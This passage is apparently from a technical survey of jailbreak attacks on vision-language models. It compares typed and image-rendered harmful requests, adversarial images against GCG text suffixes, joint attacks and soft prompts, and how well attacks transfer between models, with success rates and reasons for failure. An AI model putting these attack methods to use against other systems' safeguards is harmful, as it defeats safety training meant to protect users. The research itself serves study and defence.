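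On GPT-4o, the GCG prompts kept about a sixteenth of the success rate they had when typed, while the TAP prompts kept more than half. GCG prompts also lost a larger share of their success rate than TAP prompts on Claude and Mistral, as we would expect if an optimised suffix depends on its exact tokens. Suppose a suffix has 100 characters and the model reads each one correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others. It then reads the whole suffix correctly only 37% of the time. Because the suffix is nonsense, the model can't use context to correct a misread character as it could in an ordinary word. Even a suffix read without error reaches the language model as image tokens rather than the text tokens it was optimised for, unless the model first writes it out as text.

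However, the test does not show what the suffixes contributed. Each GCG prompt also contains a readable request, and Balakrishnan and colleagues did not test these requests without their suffixes. Qwen3-VL-4B may have answered the drawn prompts because the suffixes still worked, or because it would have answered the requests anyway. The judge was also lenient, counting any information that could help with the harmful aim as a success. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to test each request typed and drawn, with and without the suffix. Nobody appears to have published such a test, so it is still unknown whether the optimised nonsense in a suffix works when it is drawn.

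Font size mattered mainly up to the point of legibility. Letters 6 pixels high gave success rates of 0.3% to 24%, and the rates levelled off at around 10 to 12 pixels. Balakrishnan and colleagues also measured the distance between each picture and its source text in two embedding models. Across font sizes, success rates fell as this distance grew, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.93. Based on this correlation, *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes* (2026) optimises degraded pictures of text to bring their embeddings closer to that of the text.

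The distance probably reflects how legible the prompt is more than whether the attack will work. GCG and GPTFuzz prompts had smaller average distances than TAP prompts, yet they did far worse on GPT-4o when rendered as images.

Some of the drop in attack success may come from the presence of any picture, even a blank one. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, attached the same blank picture to different typed requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 63% of harmless questions on sensitive subjects with the picture, compared with 12% without it. GPT-4o mini's refusal rate rose from 12% to 46%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's hardly changed. On harmful requests, the blank picture lowered attack success by 5 to 18 points. A comparison of typed and drawn prompts should therefore also test the typed prompt with a blank picture, which Balakrishnan and colleagues did not do.

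### Missing safety training or harder recognition?

When a request written in a picture succeeds where the typed version fails, there are two obvious explanations. Developers may have used mostly text examples to train the model to refuse, so the refusals don't extend to pictures. Or the picture may make the request harder to recognise as harmful, as a code or a rare language can in text. If the gap in training is the cause, a request written clearly in a picture should still succeed more often than a typed one. If the difficulty of recognising the request is the cause, clearer writing in the picture should bring refusals back, and a typed request that is equally hard to recognise should work about as well as the picture.

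Gong and colleagues favour the missing-training explanation. In LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, the internal vectors for harmful and harmless questions formed separate groups when the questions were typed, but overlapped when they were shown as images of text, as in FigStep. The comparison with the same words typed also supports this explanation. But these models read text in images poorly by current standards, and the vectors could overlap because a model failed to recognise the words, so the overlap fits both explanations.

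Recent open models treat clear writing in a picture much more like typed text. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten of them with 472 harmful requests in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* The models refused 93% of the typed requests on average. When the request was written in the picture and the typed question was neutral, they refused 88%, ranging from 62% to 100%. With harmful pictures and the same neutral question, they refused only 65%.

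Li and colleagues also found a small set of neurons in each model, 88 on average, that contribute strongly to refusals of harmful text. They infer that reading the words in a picture reactivates this refusal mechanism. They used requests that models reliably refuse when typed, which left much more room for refusals to fall than to rise when the requests were drawn. Even so, the average difference between typed and drawn requests was only about five points. Safety training on text evidently carries over largely to drawn text, at least in these models, but less well to harmful scenes.

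Song and colleagues provide the best evidence for the recognition explanation. They put 770 harmful requests into a role-play template and drew the text as images at different resolutions. At very low resolution, the attack failed because the models could not read the text. At high resolution, it succeeded about as often as typed text. At resolutions in between, it succeeded much more often, even though the models could still transcribe most of the words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with none of the typed requests but with 42.9% of the drawn ones at the most effective resolution, where it transcribed 92% of characters correctly. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the rates were 36.7% for typed requests and 86.2% for drawn ones.

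The model's training and the words were the same at every resolution, so training alone can't explain the rise and fall. Song and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, using only typed examples, to recognise harmful text from the vectors in each layer. These classifiers recognised clear pictures of harmful text in early layers but blurred ones only in later layers. Song and colleagues measured this delay, but only hypothesise that deciphering the writing uses up resources the model needs to judge safety.

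Balakrishnan and colleagues found no such peak. In their tests, success levelled off as letters grew, and heavy blur reduced it on all four models, to 0.7% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The studies differ most on this model. Balakrishnan and colleagues' typed prompts succeeded 46.6% of the time and their best drawn versions 21.6%, while Song and colleagues' typed prompts never succeeded and their best drawn versions reached 42.9%. The choice of prompts may explain much of this difference. Balakrishnan and colleagues used texts that people had developed to work when typed, so drawing them could easily make them less effective. Song and colleagues' template had already failed on Claude as text, so drawing it could not lower its success rate.

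Azulay and colleagues' cipher makes a request hard to recognise in both text and pictures. The text and picture versions had similar success rates on five of the six models, as the recognition explanation predicts. On Claude Haiku 4.5 they differed by 30 points, which is hard to explain by difficulty of recognition alone. Missing safety training for pictures may be part of the reason, although nobody has measured whether the two versions were equally hard for that model to decode.

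An experiment could separate the two causes by varying both. Researchers could train one copy of an open model to refuse clearly drawn requests and give a second copy the same amount of extra safety training on typed text. They would then test both copies on clear, blurred and encoded drawn requests and on typed requests that are equally hard to decipher, with a blank picture as a control. If the main cause were missing training on drawn requests, the first copy should refuse them much more often than the second at every level of difficulty. If the main cause were difficulty recognising the request, both copies should refuse clear requests and fail to refuse difficult ones, whether typed or drawn. Making a model transcribe the picture before answering, as some filters do, would not separate the causes, because transcription both makes the request easier to recognise and turns it back into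 the kind of text used in safety training.

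## When the model's weights are known, does an adversarial image or an adversarial text work better?

An attacker who has a model's weights can search over pixels or over tokens. Bailey and colleagues ran both searches on the version of LLaVA built on Llama-2-13B-Chat. They had three goals: making the model reply with an exact sentence, making it copy the user's text into an email command, and jailbreaking it. They made the images with Behaviour Matching. For the text attack, they left the image input empty and used GCG, which swaps one token at a time, to find 32 tokens to add to the end of every request. The table gives success rates on requests that weren't used to train either attack.

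| Input | Exact sentence | Leaked text | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Image, budget 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Image, budget 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 76% |
| Image, budget 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 92% |
| Image, budget 16/255 | 99% | 90% | 92% |
| Image, budget 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 90% |
| Image, no limit | 100% | 100% | 64% |
| Text (GCG) | 13.5% | 0% | 82% |

Strict scoring accounts for much of the gap on the exact sentence. Most replies to the text attack contained the target sentence, followed by a few wrong tokens. The average reply was about 12 single-character edits away from a target of just under 60 characters. If Bailey and colleagues had counted any reply containing the sentence, as Carlini and colleagues did with toxic words, the text attack would have scored above 50%. They had a reason to be strict, since a garbled web address is useless and strange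 extra text may alert the user.

The difference is clearer for the leak. The text attack often produced parts of the email command but never filled it in correctly. An attack succeeded only if the model reproduced a fixed template with a different user's words in it each time. The images succeeded in most cases from 4/255 upwards.

Images and text performed similarly on jailbreaks. Where images led, they led by eight to ten points, which is about what chance might produce with 100 test requests. Text did better than images limited to 4/255 and images with no limit. Bailey and colleagues suggest that the unlimited images overfitted. They had trained the images to make the model open with a sentence agreeing to the request, and the model sometimes produced that sentence without answering. Anyone free to use any image could still choose one of the 8/255 images, so the 64% for unlimited images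 reflects a poor training target rather than a limit on what images can do.

The text attack also used fewer tokens than the image attack, though Bailey and colleagues meant the numbers to match. They chose 32 tokens because they believed LLaVA turns an image into 32 tokens, but that is the figure for MiniGPT-4. The proportions they give elsewhere imply images of 224 by 224 pixels, which LLaVA's encoder cuts into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, each of which becomes one token. The text therefore had an eighth as many tokens as the image. In the GPT-2 tests described earlier, longer texts were easier to find, so a longer suffix might have narrowed the gap.

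### The same loss and the same number of positions

Qi and colleagues matched the attacks more closely. They used MiniGPT-4, where an image fills 32 token positions, and replaced the image with 32 adversarial tokens. Both searches minimized the same loss, which fell as the model became more likely to produce 66 derogatory sentences. They expected an input that draws out such sentences to weaken the model's refusals in general. The text didn't have to look natural. The text search took about twelve times as much computation as the image search, yet its loss stayed higher than that of even the most restricted image, which had a budget of 16/255.

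They then measured the effect on the model's replies in two ways. They had the model continue 1,225 text openings chosen to invite toxic language, and used an automatic scorer, Perspective API, to count the continuations with at least one of six toxic traits. They also gave the model 40 harmful requests in four categories, collected ten replies to each, and judged by hand whether each reply complied.

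| Input | Toxic continuations | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence or crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | 34.8% | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| Image, budget 16/255 | 53.6% | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Image, budget 32/255 | 59.4% | 70.0% | 74.4% | 87.3% | 73.3% |
| Image, budget 64/255 | 67.2% | 77.7% | 84.4% | 81.3% | 53.3% |
| Image, no limit | 66.0% | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |
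| Text, 32 tokens | 54.8% | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% |

The text had a higher loss than the 16/255 image but produced slightly more toxic continuations, and a second scorer ranked them in the same order. But for requests about violence or crime, the model complied half as often with the text as with no attack. A low loss on a fixed set of sentences is evidently only a rough guide to whether an input works as a jailbreak.

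The text search was also a weak baseline because it used AutoPrompt, which GCG later outperformed by a wide margin. Qi and colleagues warned that better discrete optimisation might narrow the gap between text and image attacks.

In *White-box Multimodal Jailbreaks Against Large Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024) compared an adversarial image with a GCG text suffix on MiniGPT-4. They trained the image and the 20-token suffix on the same 66 requests to make the model begin its reply with agreement. On 100 new requests, with replies judged by hand, the suffix succeeded 50% of the time and the image 83%. Without an attack, the model already complied with 37%.

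The 33-point lead is too large to be due to chance, but 50% is a poor result for GCG. Zou and colleagues had reached 98% on Vicuna-7B, and this version of MiniGPT-4 contains the larger Vicuna-13B. Wang and colleagues judged success more strictly, requiring useful harmful content rather than just a real attempt. Even so, the suffix worked on only 68% of the requests used to train it, which suggests that the search had made limited progress.

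The image's lead also depended on the type of request. On the set of 40 requests from Qi and colleagues, the image scored 84.0% and the suffix 57.3% for violence or crime, but for hostility to humanity the image scored 6.7% and the suffix 40.0%. Wang and colleagues point out that most of the requests about hostility to humanity are questions, whereas the training requests were commands.

### Pixels and tokens have no exchange rate

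A limit of 8/255 on pixel changes can't be compared directly with a limit of 32 tokens on text. Giving both inputs the same number of positions doesn't make them equal either, because only the text positions are restricted to the vocabulary's embeddings. Computation is a better common measure, and the images did well by it, since Qi and colleagues used far more computation on the text.

The two kinds of attack also differ in how easily a person would notice them. The text attacks here produced visible nonsense, while a picture altered by 8/255 still looks like the original photograph. This matters for attacks that force an exact sentence or leak information, because the attacker has to get the input past a user. It matters much less for jailbreaks, where Bailey and colleagues found the smallest gap between image and text attacks.

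The search algorithms in *Claudini* have since far outperformed older ones, so results against GCG don't show how an image would compare with the best text attack of 2026. The target models were also small by current standards, with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

The comparison by Seeth and colleagues, described earlier, used newer models but can't fill this gap. Its inputs were meant to help the model, and an AI system rewrote its text, whereas an adversarial text attack would use a gradient search over tokens. The large number of published image attacks doesn't settle the question either. Jain and colleagues interpret the uneven coverage of different inputs as reflecting where researchers have looked rather than where the risk is greatest.

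### When images become tokens too

If images win because pixels are continuous, they should lose some of their advantage in a model that turns pictures into discrete tokens. Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, tested this on Chameleon, an early-fusion model from Meta. Chameleon's image tokeniser first computes 1,024 vectors from a picture, then replaces each vector $z_i$ with the closest entry in a fixed list of vectors $c_k$:

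$$t_i = \arg\min_k \|z_i - c_k\|.$$

The language model receives only the numbers $t_i$, in one sequence with the text tokens. A small change to a pixel usually leaves every $t_i$ the same, and occasionally replaces one with a different number. The derivative of each $t_i$ with respect to the pixels is therefore zero almost everywhere, so it gives gradient descent no direction in which to change the image.

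Rando and colleagues restored the gradient with a "tokenizer shortcut", a small network trained to approximate the missing step with a smooth function. One version maps each $z_i$ directly to a vector in the language model's embedding space. The other maps each $z_i$ to probabilities over the possible tokens, so the model receives a weighted mixture of token embeddings, much as GBDA does with words. The attacker computes the gradient through the shortcut and uses it to change the pixels.

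The researchers made a separate adversarial image or GCG text for each of 80 harmful requests. Without an attack, Chameleon-7B gave an unsafe answer to 2.5% of the requests.

| Attack | Success with the shortcut in place | Success with the real tokeniser |
|---|---|---|
| Image, embedding version | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| Image, mixture version | 71.3% | 47.5% |
| GCG text | Not applicable | 63.8% |

The paper's main claim, that images outperform text, compares the left-hand image figures with GCG. The lead, 71.3% to 63.8%, is only six requests out of 80. In those tests the shortcut was still part of the model, so the language model received vectors that its own tokeniser would never produce. When the images passed through the real tokeniser, the better version fell to 47.5%, well below GCG.

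An attacker could leave the shortcut in place only in a copy of the model that they run themselves, where they have simpler options. Rando and colleagues also jailbroke Chameleon by subtracting a refusal-associated direction from its internal vectors. This worked on 81.3% of new requests, a higher rate than any of their images achieved.

Rando and colleagues estimate that the text attack takes about three times as much computation as the image attack, a smaller gap than the factor of twelve in Qi and colleagues' experiment on MiniGPT-4. Both attacks needed about 100 steps. Each step of the image attack takes one forward and one backward pass over 1,024 image tokens, while each step of GCG, the text attack, tests 512 candidate texts of 20 tokens. Rando and colleagues count a backward pass as three times the work of a forward pass, which gives about 400,000 units for an image and 1,060,000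 for a text, a ratio of 2.7 that they round to three. The count leaves out the tokens of the request itself, which GCG may have to process again for every candidate, so the true ratio could be higher. The gap is probably smaller than on MiniGPT-4 partly because the image is longer, and 1,024 positions take far more work than 32.

Rando and colleagues also trained single images and texts to work across requests, using up to 20 requests for training and the other 80 for testing. The best universal image succeeded 72.5% of the time and the best universal text 50.0%. That image came from the embedding version of the shortcut, whose images had failed completely with the real tokeniser, so the figure probably doesn't apply to Chameleon as it is normally run. The universal images also barely transferred to other models. They never succeeded on Chameleon-30B and raised the success rate on LLaVA-1.6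 only from 8.8% to 10.0%, while the best GCG text reached 6.3% on Chameleon-30B and 41.3% on LLaVA-1.6.

The same study tested whether a defence trained only on text also protects against images. Rando and colleagues used Circuit Breakers, which retrains a model to disrupt the internal states that lead to harmful output, and then made new attacks against the protected model. The success rate fell from 71.3% to 0% for the mixture images, from 70.0% to 3.8% for the embedding images, and from 63.8% to 10.0% for GCG. On this model, the defence stopped image attacks at least as well as text attacks. However, the protected model often produced gibberish, which the researchers filtered out of the success counts, so some of the protection may have come from damage to the model.

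Some defences reject prompts with high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a sequence of tokens is under a model. Such a filter would be more likely to catch GCG texts than the adversarial images, because the texts raised the average perplexity, while the images had lower perplexity than ordinary pictures.

### Attacks through sound

Audio also tests whether continuity matters, because a recording, like an image, is a long list of finely graded numbers. *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attacked ImageBind and similar encoders by altering an input so that the encoder would match it to a chosen target. In a classification test on ImageBind, the method succeeded 100% of the time with audio and 99.6% with images, but only 37.3% with text.

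Zhang and colleagues conclude that audio attacks are about as effective as image attacks, but their retrieval test, where the altered input had to come first in a list of search results, supports this less well. Audio succeeded 65.3% of the time, while images on the same collection succeeded between 85% and 97% of the time, depending on the encoder. Text succeeded 24.3% of the time, but the attacker could change at most 10% of the tokens, and the test used a different collection, on which images also did worse. The results fit the idea that continuous inputs are easier to attack, but the tight limit on changes to the text might have produced the same order. The test also used encoders rather than chatbots, so the attacks had no refusals to overcome.

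Text is no longer at a disadvantage when the attacks are readable, because nobody has to search for odd tokens or pixel values. *The Alignment Curse* (2026) compared jailbreaks on five models that accept both text and audio, including Qwen2.5-Omni and GPT-4o-audio. Text jailbreaks had the highest average success rate. The same jailbreaks read aloud often worked at least as well as attacks designed for audio.

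Chen and Ghadiyaram delivered the same misleading answer as typed text, speech or writing on screen, and found that the ranking of the three varied by model. On one set of video questions, typed text worked best on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, at 76.9%, and on Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 46.6%, while writing on screen worked best on Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 56.7%. The advantage of images in the white-box comparisons therefore seems to come largely from the search, not from models generally giving images more weight.

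### Changing the image and the text together

An attacker who controls both inputs can optimise the image and the text together. A joint search could always leave one input unchanged, so with perfect optimisation it would do at least as well as either attack alone. Wang and colleagues built such an attack for MiniGPT-4. They first trained an image on derogatory sentences, as Qi and colleagues had done, then trained the image and a text suffix together to make the model agree to requests. A single backward pass gives the gradients for both inputs, which PGD uses to update the pixels and GCG uses to update the suffix.

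The combination succeeded on 96% of new requests, compared with 83% for the image alone. Part of this improvement came from the extra training stage. An image alone with both stages reached 89%, and an image and suffix with only the second stage reached 92%. The suffix therefore added seven to nine points, a modest gain on 100 requests.

Replacing the suffix with a second adversarial image worked less well in all four categories of the other test set, even though the image filled 32 positions and the suffix only 20. For disinformation, the rates were 68.9% with two images and 95.6% with an image and text. With two images, the model tended to repeat its agreement or stop after agreeing. Wang and colleagues suggest that the images overwhelmed the user's request, and that models trained on single images handle two badly.

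*JPS* (Chen, Cui and colleagues, 2025) separates the roles of image and text more explicitly. The altered image keeps the model from refusing, and a group of AI agents refines the text so that the answer gives the attacker what they asked for. The refinement addresses cases where a model agrees to a request but then writes nothing useful.

Work in 2026 has extended joint attacks in several directions, though few of the studies isolate what each input contributes. Song, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DIVA*, attacked VLMs that write by diffusion, meaning that they fill in a masked reply over many steps instead of producing it from left to right. The attack rewrites the request in harmless-looking words, moves the harmful part into a picture, and adds an optimised perturbation. A breakdown for one of these models, LLaDA-V, gives the success rate as they added each part:

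| Input | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original request as text | 32.9% |
| Rewritten request with the harmful picture | 41.0% |
| The same, with random noise | 44.5% |
| The same, with the optimised perturbation's pixels shuffled | 52.7% |
| The same, with the optimised perturbation intact | 58.8% |

On LLaDA-V, the arrangement of the optimised pixels accounts for about 6 of the 26 points gained. Most of the gain came from the picture, the rewording and noise with no meaningful pattern. The full attack also reached 67.7% and 69.1% on two other diffusion models, MMaDA and LLaDA2.0-Uni, which turn images into discrete tokens, so discrete image tokens don't prevent joint attacks. It's unclear how much the pixel search contributed on these two models, because the breakdown is only for LLaDA-V, which uses continuous image vectors.

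Fang, Fang and Wang (2026), in *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models*, report that a joint attack beat the best image-only attack on LLaVA, MiniGPT-4, Flamingo and BLIP-2. Their "text" perturbation is a shift in the embedding space, which doesn't correspond to words anyone could type. They describe the attacker as having no access to the model's output probabilities, yet their method estimates gradients from a loss that depends on those probabilities. On ordinary photographs, the joint attack leads by exactly 5.0 points in all twelve combinations of model and task for LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2. Independent measurements would almost never produce this pattern, so these figures are weak evidence.

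Other researchers have changed how they search for adversarial text. Pi, Yang and colleagues, in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models via Dissonance-Guided Suffix Optimization and Image–Phrase Injection*, look for tokens that are likely under an unaligned model but suppressed by the target model. They use this difference to optimize the suffix because they found token gradients a poor guide, and they combine the suffix with a phrase written in the image. *PHANTOM* (2026), a dataset of attacks on VLMs, includes a joint method in which PGD alters the image and another language model repeatedly revises the prompt. This method was much slower than the alternatives, but the researchers kept it because its images were universal.

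### Noise, compression and other processing

Websites and apps often compress or resize pictures, while a typed suffix normally reaches the model unchanged. An image attack that works in the laboratory may therefore fail after an ordinary upload. To test this, Bailey and colleagues added random noise to their exact-sentence images and, separately, saved them as JPEGs at various quality levels.

Images with larger perturbation budgets withstood noise better. "Moving patches" were the most robust to both treatments. These are squares of freely chosen pixels that the researchers placed at a random position at each training step. The squares developed recognisable letters and objects, which a person can still see through noise, and Bailey and colleagues suspect that these features control the model.

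But a moving patch is hard to hide. It had to cover about half the picture to force the exact sentence 98% of the time, and it never worked when it covered a little over a quarter. A patch in a fixed place needed only 7% of the picture to succeed 95% of the time. The attacker has to trade concealment against reliability. The tests used only a small set of requests, and Bailey and colleagues had not trained the images to survive noise or compression. An attacker could, so these results may understate how robust an image can be.

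Qi and colleagues tried a stronger treatment, DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and then uses an image-generating model to remove it. For the images made without a limit, it cut toxic continuations from 66.0% to between 31.0% and 33.8% across three noise levels, slightly below the rate for an unaltered picture. For the 16/255 image, the rate started at 53.6% and came close to the unaltered rate only at the middle noise level, where it fell to 37.5%. It stayed at 48.1% and 49.8% at the other two, although Qi and colleagues describe the treatment as effective at all three. The most heavily altered images were the easiest to clean, the opposite of what Bailey and colleagues found with plain noise, so a larger perturbation doesn't protect an attack against every kind of processing.

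## Do adversarial images work on models they were not made for, as adversarial texts do?

An attacker who has a model's weights can usually do at least as well with an image as with a text. But most commercial developers keep their weights private, so an attacker has to build the attack on a surrogate model and hope it also works on the target. By mid-2023, Zou and colleagues had built GCG suffixes on open language models that also jailbroke GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's Bard. Pixel attacks on image classifiers had been transferring between models for about a decade, and adversarial images for VLMs seemed likely to transfer too.

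In an early test, Bailey and colleagues took images that forced LLaVA-13B to output an exact sentence and showed them to BLIP-2, a VLM with a different language model. They also showed images made for BLIP-2 to LLaVA. The success rate was 0% in both directions. The researchers then optimised one image against LLaVA and InstructBLIP together by adding the two models' losses. It worked 99.8% of the time on LLaVA and 80.6% on InstructBLIP. It never worked on BLIP-2, even though they tried several starting images and step sizes and reported the run with the lowest loss on BLIP-2.

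The image did lower the loss on BLIP-2, from about 5 to between 3 and 4. If that loss is an average per token, as is usual, the typical probability of each target token rose from 0.7% to between 2% and 5%. With probabilities that low, the model would practically never produce a full sentence of a dozen target tokens. Bailey and colleagues took the drop in loss as a sign that images optimised against more models might transfer.

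### Forty models

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine, Bailey and colleagues, 2024) tested that idea on a much larger scale. The study used more than 40 open VLMs, including 18 new ones trained for it. Most came from Prismatic, a family of adapter-based models that combines a few vision encoders and language models in many ways. The researchers could then check whether an image transfers better between models that share an encoder, a language model or a training history.

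They minimised the usual loss, summed over many harmful requests and all the attacked models, with harmful and useful answers as the targets. The attacker could set every pixel freely.

Claude 3 Opus rated each reply from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful and useful to someone with bad intentions), and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0% to 100%. Their percentages are therefore average ratings, not attack success rates. A score of 50% could mean that half the replies were rated 5 and the other half 1, or that all of them were rated 3. The researchers had also tried two automatic classifiers, but dropped them because the classifiers often disagreed with the researchers' own judgments.

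In the first experiment, they attacked 30 VLMs one at a time. Every attack succeeded on its own model within 500 steps, whether or not the language model had been through safety training, but none had a clear effect on any other model. This was true even when the other model shared a vision encoder or language model with the attacked VLM, and it did not depend on the starting image or the set of requests.

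Next they optimised one image for each of three groups of eight VLMs. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group on new requests but failed on every model outside the group. Running the optimisation for tens of thousands more steps did not help.

Optimizing an image against eight models at once took about as many steps as attacking one and reached about the same loss. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that images may fail to transfer to other models because there are so many possible images. A 512-by-512-pixel image has about $10^{1{,}900{,}000}$ possible settings, whereas a 20-token suffix has at most about $10^{104}$. With so many images to choose from, the search can find one that works on all eight models but not on a ninth.

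The number of possible images may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. Even a small perturbation budget allows an enormous number of images, yet attacks within such budgets often transfer between classifiers. Transfer probably depends on which images the search tends to find. Schaeffer and colleagues say that a different optimisation method might have changed their findings, and that they do not claim transferable image attacks don't exist. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) have since reported a universal image that was built on a single surrogate and transfers to other models. They attribute the earlier failures to overfitting to the surrogate.

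### Close relatives

After these failures, Schaeffer and colleagues looked for cases where transfer should be easiest. They took VLMs that started from the same vision encoder, language model and random projector weights, and differed in only one detail of their training.

| Target model | Score without the attack | Score with the image |
|---|---|---|
| The attacked model itself | Not given | About 87.5% |
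| Same start, with additional training data | About 15% | 40% to 60% |
| The attacked model after three passes through its training data instead of one | About 30% | About 40% |
| Same start, trained in two stages instead of one | Not given | No transfer |

Additional training data weakened the attack, but much of its effect remained. The average rating on the 1-to-5 scale rose from about 1.6 to between 2.6 and 3.4, compared with 4.5 on the attacked model.

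Further training on the same data also weakened the attack. The image worked best on versions of the model saved shortly after the attacked one, and after three passes through the data it had lost most of its effect. The last ten points may be noise, since the researchers saw scores on many VLMs vary by about ten points from random sampling alone.

The failure on the model trained in two stages is more surprising. In two-stage training, developers first train the projector while the language model stays frozen, then train both together. One-stage training skips the first step. Earlier work had found that the two procedures produce equally good models. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the extra stage amounts to starting joint training with a different projector. They conclude that the way image information enters the language model is critical to transfer. The experiment doesn't fully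 isolate the projector, because the language model also changes during joint training and may change differently in the two cases.

Finally, they attacked several close relatives of a target at once. For a target trained with one extra dataset, for example, they attacked the model without that dataset and the model with two extra datasets. Two relatives worked better than one, and eight brought the score close to the ceiling on every target except the two-stage model, where even eight had no effect.

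Few attackers will have eight near-copies of a private model. The attack is more realistic against a product that a company makes by lightly fine-tuning a public VLM, because anyone can download the original and make their own variants. But the experiments with longer training suggest that the attack becomes less likely to work the longer the company trains its version.

### A disputed success

Another 2024 paper, *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model*, had reported the opposite, that images built on three versions of MiniGPT-4 transferred to four other VLMs, including LLaVA and InstructBLIP. Schaeffer and colleagues examined this claim and found several reasons to doubt it.

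The earlier paper counted any reply that did not begin with a stock refusal phrase as a success, even nonsense, and did not report how often the models complied without the attack. Its success rate on LLaVA was about 25%, roughly what Schaeffer and colleagues' VLMs scored with no attack. The earlier paper's example of transfer was a fake news article that LLaVA wrote when given the adversarial image. LLaVA wrote almost the same article when Schaeffer and colleagues gave it the same request without any image.

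They admit they are not sure what explains the discrepancy. But the missing baseline alone makes the claim unconvincing, because any image, even an ordinary photograph, will appear to transfer to a model that often complies anyway.

### Text on the same family of models

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, tested text attacks in a similar way. They used GCG to build suffixes on pairs of Prismatic VLMs from a set of 16, then tried each suffix on the other 14. The models combined language models from the Gemma, Mistral and Llama families with three kinds of vision encoder. GPT-4.1-mini judged how harmful and helpful the replies were.

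Every suffix worked on at least some of the other models. A single suffix could succeed 0% of the time on one model and 100% on another. Success tended to be higher when the tested model's language model came from the same family as the attacked pair's, while the vision encoder seemed to matter little. Some of the successful suffixes produced harmful replies that looked nothing like the target openings, so these suffixes had apparently weakened the models' refusals in general.

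The models received no picture in these tests. Without one, a VLM is essentially its language model, somewhat altered by visual training, so it is unsurprising that the vision encoder had little influence. Many of the 14 targets also contained a language model related to one used to build the suffix, so the highest results may come from transfer between closely related models. The transfer was also unreliable, with results ranging from 0% to 100%.

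Even so, adversarial images transfer less well than adversarial texts. Many of Schaeffer and colleagues' targets also shared a language model with the attacked VLM, but this did not help their images transfer. They also attacked eight models at a time, while Gupta and colleagues needed only two. The universal images that Rando and colleagues built on Chameleon also transferred poorly.

### Vectors with no words behind them

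Unlike a suffix, which consists of words, an image gives the language model vectors that need not match any word. To see whether this could explain the difference, Gupta and colleagues attacked text-only language models with soft prompts, which are optimised input vectors. Only someone who runs the model can insert soft prompts, so they are no threat to a commercial chatbot. But like image tokens, they need not match any word, and they can be tested without a picture, an encoder or a projector.

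A soft prompt's vectors must have the length that the receiving model expects, so Gupta and colleagues sorted eight Llama, Mistral and Qwen models into three groups by vector length. They attacked each model five times and tried the resulting soft prompts on the other models in its group.

Attacks on the original models succeeded from some random starts and failed from others, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that this instability limits what they can conclude. But even the soft prompts that succeeded on the original models had almost no effect on other models, so weakness alone does not explain the failure to transfer.

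They then repeated the experiment with closely related models. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three datasets and saved copies during training, which gave them 13 models including the original. Soft prompts transferred consistently between these models, and many worked as well on the new model as on the one they were made for.

To explain the difference, the researchers ran the same 100 texts through pairs of models and compared the resulting internal vectors. The average cosine similarity was above 0.9 for the fine-tuned versions and below 0.05 for unrelated models, where the same text produced vectors nearly at right angles.

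A second measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), gave a different picture. CKA compares the relations among the vectors within each model, for instance whether both models place the same two texts close together. It doesn't change if one model's whole set of vectors is rotated. The fine-tuned versions scored above 0.99, but unrelated models ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99. In some unrelated pairs, then, the two models may have arranged the texts in much the same way and merely pointed the arrangement in a different direction. (High scores can also have a duller cause. The formula in the paper leaves out the usual centring step, so a large component that all the vectors share would raise the score.)

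### One function, two representations

Gupta and colleagues use the idea of a rotated arrangement to explain why some attacks transfer and others don't. Consider a network that turns an input $x$ into an internal vector $\phi(x)$ with $H$ numbers, then computes its output by multiplying that vector by fixed weights $w$, called the readout:

$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x).$$

Now build a second network from the first. Multiply its internal vectors by $Q^{-1}$, where $Q$ is any invertible matrix, and adjust the readout to $Q^{\top}w$ to compensate. The two changes cancel:

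$$\tilde f(x) = (Q^{\top} w) \cdot \big(Q^{-1}\phi(x)\big) = w \cdot \phi(x) = f(x).$$

The networks give the same output for every input, but they represent the input differently.

Suppose an attacker changes the input from $x$ to $x + \delta$. The networks agree on every input, including this one, so the attack does the same harm to both. Gupta and colleagues call this a data-space attack.

In a representation-space attack, the attacker adds $\delta$ to the internal vector instead. The first network's output then changes by $w \cdot \delta$. In the second network the result is

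$$(Q^{\top} w)\cdot\big(Q^{-1}\phi(x) + \delta\big) = w\cdot\phi(x) + w \cdot Q\delta,$$

so the output changes by $w \cdot Q\delta$. The second network has adjusted its readout to vectors in its own coordinates, but the attacker's change is still in the first network's coordinates.

For example, let $w = (3, 4)$, and let the attacker add $\delta = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1 and points in the same direction as $w$. The first network's output rises by 5, the most any change of this length can produce. If $Q$ turns vectors by 90 degrees, then $Q\delta = (-0.8, 0.6)$, and the second network's output changes by $3 \times (-0.8) + 4 \times 0.6 = 0$. If $Q$ turns them by 180 degrees, the second network's output falls by 5.

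In general the attacker's best change points along $w$. If $Q$ is a rotation, the share of the harm that carries over is

$$R = \frac{w \cdot Qw}{\|w\|^2} = \cos\theta,$$

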